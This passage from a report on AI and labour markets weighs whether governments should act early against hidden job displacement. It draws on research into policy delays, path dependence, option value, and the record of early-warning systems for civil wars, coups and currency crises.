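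Firms may stop hiring before AI can do the work. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes managers who see plausible output from an AI system, conclude that it has replaced the skill needed to produce it, and hold back on hiring. The harm builds up more slowly, as experienced staff spend time checking the output and fewer juniors learn the trade. Rohde draws mostly on software development and offers no new data. He cites a 2025 trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems. In that trial, experienced programmers working on their own large projects were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the trial is still a reason to doubt a firm's own impression of what AI has done for it.

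Someone could also use the observation gap to dismiss any reassuring statistic. Chen avoids this by stating that his prediction fails if workers in AI-exposed occupations have faster wage growth or lower unemployment than comparable workers through 2028. A government that takes hidden displacement seriously needs a similar rule, or it will suspect damage regardless of the evidence.

### How long a response takes

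Chen estimates how long different kinds of policy take to come into effect:

| Response | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Interest rates and other monetary policy | About 1 to 6 months |
| Existing unemployment insurance and progressive taxes | 0 to 6 months |
| New transfers and tax changes | 1 to 3 years |
| Retraining, shorter working weeks and new labour institutions | 3 to 10 years |

The fast responses mostly relieve symptoms. A central bank can make borrowing cheaper within weeks, but that doesn't give a redundant clerk a new occupation. The measures that deal with displacement itself are the slowest. Chen's figures for these delays are rough ranges that aren't derived from a count of past laws, but the European Union's experience fits them. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, and that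 labour market disruption still falls largely outside its scope.

Governments can move much faster in a visible emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress approved payments to most households about two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19, and the first payments arrived in April. That speed also depended on the tax authority already having most people's details and the government being able to borrow cheaply, so waiting for a crisis won't necessarily shorten the delay. Everyone could also see the emergency, whereas slow economic damage may never create a moment when legislators feel they have to act. The premise that responses take years is therefore more convincing for gradual erosion than for sudden shocks.

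### Losing the means to respond

The case for looking early depends mainly on the premise that delay uses up the means of response. *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* (Humayoon, 2025), a working paper summarised on the European Commission's Futurium website, argues that economic damage becomes dangerous when it destroys the resources needed to repair it. Falling wages reduce tax revenue, and governments under financial pressure cut staff or lose them. Public services get worse, people trust the state less, and support for major reform collapses. Households borrow to keep spending, which hides the problem until they default and banks stop lending.

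Humayoon calls one part of this the "redistribution paradox". A basic income or a public jobs programme needs tax revenue from the same flow of wages and spending that AI is shrinking. He concludes that governments should save for redistribution in advance, for example in a public fund that takes a share of the gains from AI. In his scheme, the best time to do this is an early stage when people can already see some problems but governments can still tax, borrow and administer.

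His paper describes what could happen but has no data on how likely it is. The paradox also weakens if the state shifts taxes from wages to capital, so the harder thing to preserve may be a majority willing to make that change. In the American research on robots, turnout fell in the places most exposed to them. If the people who would gain from redistribution stop voting while the owners of AI grow richer, a government could lack a coalition willing to tax that income, even when there is plenty of it. This is a conjecture, but more economic growth would not repair such a political loss.

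Delay can also make arrangements harder to change. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Paul Pierson, 2000) explains how. Pierson uses *path dependence* to mean a process in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn contains 1,000 balls, a single draw changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The early draws therefore have a large influence on the final mixture, although nobody can predict which colour they will favour.

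Pierson argued that politics is especially prone to this. People who gain power can use it to change the rules in their own favour, laws and constitutions are often deliberately hard to change, and voters struggle to trace a bad result to its cause. Politics also has nothing as effective as market competition for removing arrangements that work badly.

Something similar could happen with AI. Herrera, who applies the idea of lock-in to the AI economy, notes that a technology becomes infrastructure once organisations arrange their work around it and can't replace it without serious disruption. A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around one company's AI model has little power to resist a price rise. Lost skills can also be hard to replace. If law firms took on no trainees for five years, they would later lack a generation of experienced lawyers, and couldn't train replacements quickly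 however much they spent.

Path dependence makes late change harder but rarely impossible. The United States broke up AT&T in 1984, after the telephone company had dominated its industry for decades. Pierson's theory doesn't specify when a particular path closes, so it supports acting early but doesn't show how much time a government has.

### The cost of starting early

Retraining a few hundred clerks while their employer is still profitable should be cheaper than rescuing a town after the employer has gone. Acting early also works better in Chen's simulations. When AI adoption is rapid, a large transfer programme that begins after six months keeps the labour share above 40 per cent, while one less than a third of that size that begins after more than two years lets it fall by more than 40 per cent. Both size and timing differ here, but even when Chen holds size constant, the crisis deepens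 roughly in line with the delay. However, he built the model so that late transfers deepen the crisis, so its results illustrate that assumption and are not evidence for it.

Starting early also means paying for some measures that nobody turns out to need. If a scheme costs one-fifth as much when started early as when started late, starting early saves money on average only when the chance of needing it is greater than one in five.

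### An illustrative timeline

Whether waiting works depends on how the time a government needs compares with the time it has. Suppose statisticians need two years to confirm that AI is reducing employment, parliament needs eighteen months to pass a law, and the labour ministry needs one year to implement it. All these numbers are illustrative. The response arrives after:

*2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 years*

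Suppose a slow government that waits for confirmation of a problem needs 4.5 years in total to confirm it and respond. If the government loses its capacity to respond after four years, perhaps because its coalition has broken up or lenders have lost confidence, the response would come six months too late. If that capacity lasts ten years, the government has 5.5 years to spare and could sensibly use some of that time to collect better evidence.

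A government with only four years could also reorganise the sequence:

| Approach | Time until the response arrives | If capacity lasts 4 years | If capacity lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the trend, then legislate | 4.5 years | 6 months too late | 5.5 years to spare |
| Start legislating after one year of data | 3.5 years | 6 months to spare | 6.5 years to spare |
| Pass a standby law now, and use it only after confirmation | 3 years | 1 year to spare | 7 years to spare |

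The standby law is attractive because it lets the government prepare early but still wait the full two years for confirmation before acting. The difficulty is persuading a parliament to spend time on a problem that may never arise.

A delay in noticing the problem would shrink all these margins. If a hiring freeze went unnoticed for a year before statisticians began to study it, the ordinary sequence would take 5.5 years. But nobody has measured how long the capacity to respond lasts, and it probably declines gradually.

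### Resilience instead of anticipation

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out a classic case against relying on anticipation, which he defined as predicting dangers and preventing them before they do harm. He contrasted it with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and that money spent on those that never occur is not available for those that do. Preventing every error also stops people from learning by trial and error. General resources such as wealth, knowledge and flexible organisations help against dangers that nobody foresaw.

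This is a serious objection to planning specifically for AI. A government that retrained clerks as programmers a few years ago might now regret it, since AI also writes code. Good unemployment insurance would help anyone who lost their job, whatever the reason.

Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense for dangers that people can predict and understand well. His argument also depends on errors being noticeable and survivable. Trial and error works badly if a hiring freeze stays hidden for years, or if the damage reaches the parliament and civil service that would have to correct the mistake. Governments can also look for vulnerability without predicting a particular danger. A government that checks whether its unemployment system could handle twice as many claims is measuring its own resilience, and Wildavsky's reasoning supports doing so.

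### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the assumption that governments have little time. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. New AI methods can appear suddenly, but companies then have to build products, people have to change how they work, and organisations have to restructure. Electric power brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and methods. Many people can also try a tool before businesses reorganise around it. In a survey from August 2024, which is now old, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per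 cent of working hours.

If AI changes the economy slowly, governments may still be able to respond after they have confirmed a trend and legislated. Several critics accept the economic part of this argument. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed that effects on the labour market would be slow, but thought the dangers of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), reports that he cited average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Growth and total unemployment are broad figures that would lag if Chen is right. Rising employment in the vulnerable jobs is better evidence, since a long hiring freeze should eventually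 reduce it.

Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, on the oliviahelens newsletter, grants that the two are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that gradual early effects don't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan himself defends the comparison "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and adds that even then no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

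Adoption that is slow on average could still do rapid damage in places. *AI as Normal Technology* mentions substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. Even before companies reorganise, they can freeze hiring because of what they expect AI to do. Satisfaction with democracy can also fall before then, since the Vienna research found that believing AI destroys jobs is enough to lower it.

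The disagreement about policy is narrower than the one about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can put well-grounded probabilities on AI risks, so they prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their list includes early warning systems, protection for the free press and fair labour markets. They object mainly to restricting people's freedom to prevent harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, observes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on AI's present harms, and it counts labour displacement among them.

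Resilience also depends on a capable government. The 2026 reply admits that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government has found difficult. If government capacity is already weak, even a long transition may not produce a good response.

### The value of waiting

Even a government that expects serious damage may do better to wait if it can learn more and its policies are hard to reverse. Suppose a retraining centre costs 100, which the government can't recover, and there is an even chance that workers will need it. If they do, a centre built now is worth 240, and if they don't, it is worth nothing. In this illustrative case, building now has an expected gain of:

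*0.5 × 240 − 100 = 20*

Suppose instead that the government waits a year, learns for certain whether workers need the centre, and builds only if they do. The delay reduces the centre's value from 240 to 200. The expected gain is now:

*0.5 × (200 − 100) = 50*

Waiting is better, although building now is also worthwhile. Economists call the difference in expected gain an option value, because it comes from keeping the choice open. Whether waiting is better depends on how much harm the delay does and whether the decision can be reversed. If waiting reduced the centre's value to 120, the expected gain from waiting would be only 10, and the government should build now. If the government could sell an unwanted centre for 60, building now would be worth 50, the same as waiting a year in the original example.

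Laws can be hard to change once they are passed. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to act urgently, but it also warns that the AI Act will be difficult to amend and may commit European institutions to rules that don't suit the way AI develops. The Act's slow passage is therefore a reason to start early, but also to avoid starting with the wrong law. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that regulation can fix categories too soon. For example, a rule that treats all AI in insurance as high-risk covers software that decides claims as well as software that only reads scanned forms.

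Waiting is only worthwhile if the evidence improves in the meantime. A government that postpones a decision for two years without collecting data on hiring will have lost two years and learned little. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, acknowledges that uncertainty makes delay tempting but warns that it has its own risks. The essay argues for keeping options open, on the assumption that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.

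### Speed and reversibility

Supporters of early detection have to assume that damage can happen faster than the usual process of confirming a problem, passing a law and implementing it, and that the damage is hard to undo. Wildavsky's position instead requires that people notice errors in time and that institutions survive them. Narayanan and Kapoor have to assume that adoption stays slow enough for institutions to adapt, including in the occupations and regions that change first. Those who prefer to wait have to assume that evidence improves faster than the situation deteriorates, and that a mistaken policy is harder to reverse than the damage it was meant to prevent.

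These assumptions can differ between problems within the same country. A government that loses a year's tax revenue can usually recover by borrowing, but a country that loses its independent electoral commission may not get it back, because the people who would have to restore it may have won their seats because it was gone. A short delay is therefore easier to defend for a retraining scheme than for election protections.

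Monitoring is also much easier to reverse than most of the policies it might lead to. A government can start collecting better data on hiring and stop if the data prove useless, whereas a new tax or employment law is harder to withdraw. Looking early can therefore be justified on weaker assumptions than acting early. The warning signs must still provide some information, because a poor warning system can lead a government to waste money on false alarms or to believe it has nothing to worry about when no warning comes.

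## How well have earlier warning systems foreseen political and financial crises?

Political scientists and economists have been building early warning systems since the 1990s, mainly for civil wars, coups and currency crises. The best clearly do better than guessing, but most of their warnings are false alarms, and several did worse when researchers tested them on new events.

### How to score a warning

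Forecasters of political crises usually count cases in country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. Suppose a system covers 1,000 country-years and breakdown follows in 20 of them, a base rate of 2 per cent. Its hit rate is 80 per cent, so it gives a warning before 16 of the 20 breakdowns. Its false alarm rate is 20 per cent, so it also gives 196 warnings in the 980 country-years without a breakdown. Some real systems come close to these illustrative figures.

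| | Breakdown follows | No breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No warning | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 warnings come true, or about 7.5 per cent. With a base rate *b*, a hit rate *h* and a false alarm rate *f*, the general formula is:

*Share of warnings that come true = b h / (b h + (1 − b) f)*

When breakdown is rare, there are so many peaceful cases that even a modest false alarm rate produces more false warnings than true ones. For half of the warnings in this example to come true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

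The warnings are still useful. A government that receives one should raise its estimate of the chance of civil war from 2 per cent to 7.5 per cent, and without one it can lower the estimate to about 0.5 per cent. A 7.5 per cent chance might well justify sending a mediator, but probably not evacuating the capital.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a warning system works. The system in the example is 80 per cent accurate, since it classifies 800 of the 1,000 cases correctly, but a system that never gave a warning would be 98 per cent accurate.

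Researchers often report a measure called AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case that ended in breakdown than to a randomly chosen case that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is convenient for comparing models because it doesn't depend on how common breakdowns are or on the risk score that triggers a warning. For the same reason, an official can't tell from an AUC how often warnings will be correct.

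A good score also means little if the model is tested on the same crises used to build it. Anyone who tries enough variables will find some combination that fits past crises, partly by chance. The fair test is to build the model without some of the cases, preferably the most recent years, and score it only on the cases left out.

### The Political Instability Task Force

In 1994 the US government set up the State Failure Task Force at the request of Vice President Al Gore, whom Leon Fuerth advised. The group, made up of academics consulting for the Central Intelligence Agency, later became the Political Instability Task Force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes its best-known model.

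The model forecasts civil wars, sudden collapses of state authority, and abrupt regime changes, including coups against democracies. It also covers genocides, which almost always occurred alongside one of these other crises. The loss of democracy counts only if a country drops at least six points on a 21-point scale within three years, so slow erosion of democratic checks might never count.

The researchers found 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, which began in only 1.9 per cent of country-years. They borrowed a method that doctors use to study rare diseases. For each of the 117 episodes with usable data, they chose three countries in the same region that had remained stable and compared conditions two years before the instability began. For example, if an African country became unstable in 1969, they compared its conditions in 1967 with those in three African countries that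 were stable from 1965 to 1971.

The final model needs only four variables:

- **Regime type.** The most dangerous type is a partial democracy with factionalism, where leaders face competitive elections but politics is a winner-take-all fight between polarised blocs. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy.
- **Infant mortality**, compared with the world average. The odds of instability were nearly seven times higher for a country at the 75th percentile than for one at the 25th.
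- **Conflict nearby**, meaning armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries.
- **Discrimination by the state** against at least one minority, which roughly doubled the odds.

With these four variables, the model correctly classified about 82 per cent of both the unstable and the stable cases two years ahead, and about 75 per cent four years ahead.

Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well the model would have worked for an analyst who started using it in 1994. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the model on earlier data, ranked the world's countries by risk and treated the top fifth as warnings. The model gave warnings before 18 of the 21 cases of instability that began in that decade. It also gave 233 false alarms, so about 7 per cent of its warnings came true, almost the same as in the illustrative example. A country with a warning was about four times as likely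 as the average country to become unstable.

This was not quite a fair test. The imaginary analyst used only earlier data to weight the four variables, but the researchers had chosen those variables after searching through data up to 2003, so the choice already reflected most of the crises that the model then "predicted". The researchers discovered four of the 21 cases only later. The model placed three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging but based on very few cases.

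Inequality, inflation, recession and public debt added nothing to the forecasts once the four variables were in the model. Goldstone and colleagues concluded that political institutions matter more than economic conditions. Another explanation is that economic distress contributes to crises by making politics more factional, in which case economic data would add little to a model that already measures factionalism. The model can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures factionalism without accounting for its causes.

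### Inflated probabilities and changing causes

In *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, King and Zeng (2001) were the first independent scholars to evaluate the State Failure Task Force's earlier work. They found that the task force had overestimated the probabilities of conflict, drawn biased conclusions about causes and exaggerated how well its forecasts performed. They also called its data the best in existence and said the errors were easy to correct.

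The case-control method, borrowed from medicine, can inflate probabilities. In a sample with three calm countries for each unstable one, the odds of instability are 1 to 3. At a real-world base rate of 2 per cent, they are 1 to 49, so the sample makes the odds look about 16 times higher than they are. If a model built on this sample estimates an even chance of instability for a country, the true figure is about 6 per cent. The ranking of countries stays the same, so a model can correctly identify which countries are in most danger while greatly overstating that danger. Goldstone and colleagues used King and Zeng's correction for this inflation when they ranked countries by estimated risk in their later model.

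Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the 2010 model on other periods and found that its performance varied. It performed best between 1995 and 2004, the decade Goldstone's team had used for its test, and relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, explained only part of the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Some of the decline may also have occurred because researchers chose variables that happened to suit a particular set of years.

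Other systems also did poorly at foreseeing the Arab uprisings. Margolis (2012), in *Estimating State Instability*, looked up Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria in four published rankings of fragile or unstable states for 2007 to 2010. Each ranking listed at least 30 other countries as being at greater risk. In 2010 the Failed States Index placed Libya 111th and Tunisia 118th, and the revolt in Tunisia began that December.

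Comparing several rankings would not have helped much either. Marshall (2008) surveyed 22 models of political risk in *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States*. The models had different aims but used similar combinations of indicators, and the established systems largely agreed in their ratings of individual countries. Marshall saw this as a sign that researchers understood what makes a state strong or weak. But systems built from much the same data will also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of that understanding than it seems.

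Margolis argued in a CIA journal that leaders do not need a complex model to know that Somalia is fragile, but do need to know what form a crisis might take. Leaders could not have used a general warning about Libya to judge whether to expect repression, a coup or a civil war.

### Current systems

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a joint project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). According to Uppsala University's *VIEWS* page, it publishes monthly forecasts of armed conflict up to three years ahead, with estimates of how many people will die in whole countries and in small squares of a map grid.

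Forecasting conflict deaths gives researchers far more outcomes to check their forecasts against than forecasting the start of a civil war. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which uses VIEWS as the benchmark for a new model, counted 77 countries with at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. VIEWS also invites other research teams to compete. For *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), teams had to submit their models before the forecast period began, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

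VIEWS forecasts still depend heavily on where people have recently died. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS had forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 squares reached that level, and its map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. A competing model had forecast 8 squares. The paper promotes the competing model and the comparison covers one small area, so it is weak evidence of how VIEWS performs overall. Recent deaths are a sensible basis for forecasting an existing war, but they are much less useful for a country that has been peaceful for decades, because the previous year's deaths will still be close to zero when a conflict begins.

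In a PRIO statement, Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, describes its forecasts as "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties". Diplomacy and peacebuilding can change what happens, so a warning may fail to come true because somebody acted on it.

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's server, reports a much better score, an AUC of 0.95, for a model that identifies risks 6 to 12 months ahead. It uses data on 5,830 country-years from 2000 to 2023, with 662 cases of instability. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when it was posted.

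It is unclear from the abstract whether the test years came after the years used to build the model. If the researchers split the country-years at random, the model might have been trained on Somalia in 2011 and 2013 and tested on Somalia in 2012. Two of its main predictors, population and GDP per person, change slowly and differ between countries, so they could effectively identify each country. The model would then score well by recognising countries that are usually unstable, without having learned to spot a stable country that is about to become unstable. Without results for later years that were not used to build the model, the 0.95 is not evidence that it can forecast.

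The preprint also has a base rate of 11.36 per cent, about six times the rate at which new episodes began in the Task Force data, so it must use a broader definition of instability, which may include years in the middle of a conflict. The base rate affects what share of warnings would come true. An AUC of 0.95 could mean, for example, a hit rate of 88 per cent and a false alarm rate of 12 per cent. With those rates, nearly half of the warnings would come true at the preprint's base rate, compared with about 13 per cent at a base rate of 2 per cent.

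By contrast, the Barcelona School of Economics paper *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a system trained on news from 1989 to 2014 and tested on later news, up to October 2025. The system, built by Laura Mayoral and four colleagues, compares the meaning of newspaper headlines from more than 170 countries with that of sample headlines about coups, leaders evading term limits, and attacks on judicial independence. It identified these events better than methods that search for particular words.

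That test measured how well the system detects events already reported in newspapers. The system also produces forecasts for the next 12 months, which the researchers say distinguish "relatively well" between periods of higher and lower risk. It depends on newspapers being free to report, and a government that attacks its courts may also attack its press. Even so, it covers some of the gradual damage to democracy that the Task Force model would miss.

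### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, who began as a population biologist, made perhaps the most famous forecast of unrest in a rich democracy. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he predicted that political instability would grow in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade, and would probably peak in the United States around 2020.

He based it partly on structural-demographic theory, an account of why large societies go through periods of turmoil. Jack Goldstone, who later worked on the Task Force model, first developed the theory. Peter Turchin's website's *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory* lists three causes of instability: falling living standards for ordinary people, too many people competing for elite positions ("elite overproduction"), and a state in financial trouble. Turchin multiplies measures of the three to produce a political stress index:

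*Political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress*

Mass mobilisation potential rises when wages grow more slowly than the economy and when more people are young and live in cities. Elite mobilisation potential rises when there are more elite members per government position and their incomes are under pressure. State fiscal distress combines public debt with distrust of the state. Turchin multiplies the three parts, so the index would almost double if each rose by a quarter.

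The forecast also used a simpler pattern. According to the science writer Elyse DeFranco, Turchin had observed that unrest surged about every 50 years, most recently around 1970. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, he and a colleague reported in a retrospective that instability had increased dramatically in the United States and Western Europe over the decade. The attack on the US Capitol followed in January 2021.

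Turchin deserves credit for publishing a forecast ten years ahead, with a date, when he could easily have been wrong. But it was a single forecast, and he helped to judge it. He gave no probability and didn't say how much unrest would count as a success. The retrospective measured events such as demonstrations and riots, which democracies often survive. If the theory implied a 90 per cent chance of rising unrest and a sceptic would have said 50 per cent, the result should raise an undecided person's confidence in the theory modestly, from 50 to about 64 per cent.

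The evidence for a 50-year cycle is thinner. Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, found that violent periods tend to follow one another more than they would by chance in Chinese records going back more than two thousand years and in American records compiled by Turchin. The pattern was weak or absent in the sparser European records. Clustering is different from a regular cycle, and forecasters can't use it to predict which year will be violent. Jochim and Bornholdt also propose a warning sign, the splintering of a population into many opinion groups, but it has worked only in their simulated society.

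Critics have focused on elite overproduction. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* argues that Turchin sometimes uses "elite" to mean people with high incomes and sometimes to mean those in rare positions such as elected office. Francis Fukuyama similarly complained that the category might cover the top 1 per cent, the top 10 per cent or anyone with a degree.

Persuasion then tests two definitions of the elite. If the elite means people with degrees, they seem to be doing well. Households headed by Americans with a bachelor's degree had a median income of $117,600, compared with $80,610 for all households, and only about 5 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed. If it means people in rare positions, such as professors and novelists, there have always been more aspirants than places. Persuasion accepts that a shortage of suitable work can be dangerous in a country that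 is modernising quickly. In 1960 South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb.

Because the theory's central term is so flexible, supporters can fit it to almost any evidence. If graduates prosper, supporters can point to failed candidates for Congress instead. Persuasion also argues that Turchin's own data contradict his model, because riots in four northern US states peaked around 1825 to 1835 and then declined, whereas the model predicts a rise in the 1850s and 1860s. This objection is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because data can contradict only a theory that makes a definite prediction. The charge probably applies to the looser, popular version of the theory but not to Turchin's mathematical models.

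The obvious remedy is to define the elite beforehand and keep the definition fixed. Turchin and Georg Orlandi moved in this direction in their 2025 study of Japan. They set out numerical measures for each cause of instability, projected them to 2050 and promised to check the results after ten years. If AI closed off junior professional jobs to graduates, as Chen expects hiring freezes to do, the theory could be tested more clearly in other rich countries too.

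### Why revolts take people by surprise

Even perfect economic and political statistics might not predict a revolt. The economist Timur Kuran explained why in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. People under repressive governments often hide what they think, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*. Each person has a threshold, the amount of public opposition they need to see before they join in. Nobody knows other people's thresholds, and many don't know their own until they reach them.

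A simplified version of Kuran's example uses ten citizens. One will protest alone. Two will join once they see two others protesting, and the remaining seven need to see 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others. Only the first person protests, because nobody else is willing to be second. Now suppose one of the two who need to see two others has a bad day at work and becomes willing to join after seeing one. That person joins, then the third person follows, and so on until all ten are protesting.

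The two societies are almost identical, but the first has a lone protester and the second has a revolution. Even a pollster who somehow learned everyone's thresholds would find that the average had fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

Kuran reports that a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, researchers asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. Once a regime has fallen, people admit to grievances they used to hide, and historians can collect so many of them that the revolution starts to look inevitable.

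Researchers may be able to tell that a government has become vulnerable, but the date of a revolt can depend on small changes in what a few people think. Hidden opinions should be less of a problem in a democracy, where people can vote in secret and speak freely to pollsters. Even there, voters may hide opinions that their colleagues or neighbours would dislike, and a politician may not know how many allies would support an attack on the courts until somebody tries one.

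### Currency crises and the crash of 2008

Economists have a great advantage over political scientists because financial crises are more common than political ones. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart studied 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995 in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998). They counted a crisis when a country's currency fell sharply, its central bank lost a large part of its foreign reserves defending the currency, or both.

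Their *signals method* looks at one indicator at a time, such as exports, share prices or the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for differences in prices between countries). The indicator gives a signal in any month when it crosses a threshold. The signal is correct if a crisis follows within 24 months and a false alarm if it does not. The economists scored each indicator by dividing the false alarm rate by the hit rate, both measured in months:

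*Noise-to-signal ratio = (share of calm months with a signal) / (share of pre-crisis months with a signal)*

An indicator that gave signals at random would have a ratio of 1. For each indicator, the economists tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the lowest ratio. A low threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms, while a high one may miss most crises. They set the threshold as a percentile of the indicator's history in each country, so a country with an unstable economy needed a larger change to set off a signal.

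The real exchange rate was the best indicator. When a currency had become unusually expensive, exporters struggled and investors began to expect a fall. The indicator gave a signal in about 25 per cent of pre-crisis months and 5 per cent of calm months, a ratio of about 0.2. About two-thirds of its signals were followed by a crisis within 24 months. Much of the difference between that share and the Task Force's 7 per cent comes from the base rate. With 76 crises and a window of 24 months before each one, more than a quarter of all the months in the study were pre-crisis months.

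The economists had also scored their thresholds on the same crises they had used to choose them. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 soon provided new cases for testing. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) asked how useful three existing models would have been in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts. The signals method did better than guessing, but it missed most crises and most of its alarms were false. Berg and Pattillo improved it with some plausible changes, but still thought even the best models would have limited predictive power.

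The 2008 crash was a further test, this time centred on rich countries. Rose and Spiegel (2012), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, compared 107 countries. They measured how badly each one suffered by its economic growth, share prices, credit rating and exchange rate. They then searched data from 2006 and earlier for possible predictors, including house prices, bank regulation and trade deficits. Most of the commonly cited causes had no reliable connection with how badly a country suffered.

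This was easier than forecasting the crisis in 2006 would have been, because Rose and Spiegel already knew that it had happened and when. But their method left out how a crisis spreads between countries. A German bank could lose money on American mortgages even if German house prices had barely moved, and no German indicator would have shown the danger.

Later studies were more hopeful. Frankel and Saravelos (2012) found that countries with larger foreign reserves came through the 2008 crisis better. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) examined crises around the world since the Second World War. After three years of rapid growth in both borrowing and asset prices, the chance of a financial crisis in the next three years was about 40 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent in normal times. More than half of these booms therefore passed without a crisis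 within three years, but few political indicators show regulators such a clear increase in risk. Because the study was designed with knowledge of the 2008 crisis, the next boom will be a better test of its findings.

### What carries over to rich democracies

Rich democracies have had very few political breakdowns to learn from. The Task Force list covers almost half a century, but its only Western European cases outside Cyprus are the fall of France's Fourth Republic in 1958, the Greek coup of 1967 and the conflict in Northern Ireland from 1971. It has no American cases because, as King and Zeng noted, the task force had to leave the United States out of its analyses.

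With so few cases, researchers can't tell a good system from a bad one. A system with a 50 per cent chance of detecting each breakdown would detect all three one time in eight. False alarms would also be a bigger problem. Suppose the base rate in rich democracies is 0.3 per cent, and a system has the same 80 per cent hit rate and 20 per cent false alarm rate as in the first example. Only about 1.2 per cent of its warnings would be correct, and a minister who received one every few years would soon start ignoring them.

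Researchers could add cases from poorer countries, but they would have to assume that instability has the same causes in rich democracies. The Task Force's variables barely distinguish one rich democracy from another. Infant mortality is low in all of them, few have four neighbours at war, and Goldstone and colleagues classified every OECD country as a full democracy. The model's risk estimate would rise sharply if one of these countries became a partial democracy with factionalism, but by then its democratic checks would already be weakening. A new technology makes relying on past cases even riskier. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the causes of instability can change within a decade or two, and none of the historical data include an economy in which AI does much of the work.

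Researchers can get more data by studying smaller political events. Attacks on judicial independence and attempts to evade term limits happen more often than the collapse of a democracy, so researchers can test warnings about them sooner, as the Barcelona team has begun to do. But most countries survive such episodes, so a model could predict conflicts between governments and judges well and still fail to identify which ones end in the loss of democratic checks.

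Financial warning signs should apply to AI-driven change better than political ones, because banking crises have hit rich countries many times and economists have long records of them. They would be particularly relevant to borrowing for data centres. If companies borrowed heavily to build them, Herrera's loop, in which expectations of productivity attract money that pays for more infrastructure, could turn into an ordinary credit boom. Economists can compare such a boom with earlier ones in railways, property and shares, but they have no similar record of what happens to a democracy when firms stop hiring junior staff.

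## What signs of economic strain from AI are being watched now, and what do they show?

Several teams have started tracking the jobs that AI might affect, mostly in the United States. So far they have found no general rise in unemployment or layoffs that they can link to AI. They have found signs that American firms are hiring fewer people in their early twenties into jobs that AI can do, but they disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

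### How researchers score an occupation's exposure

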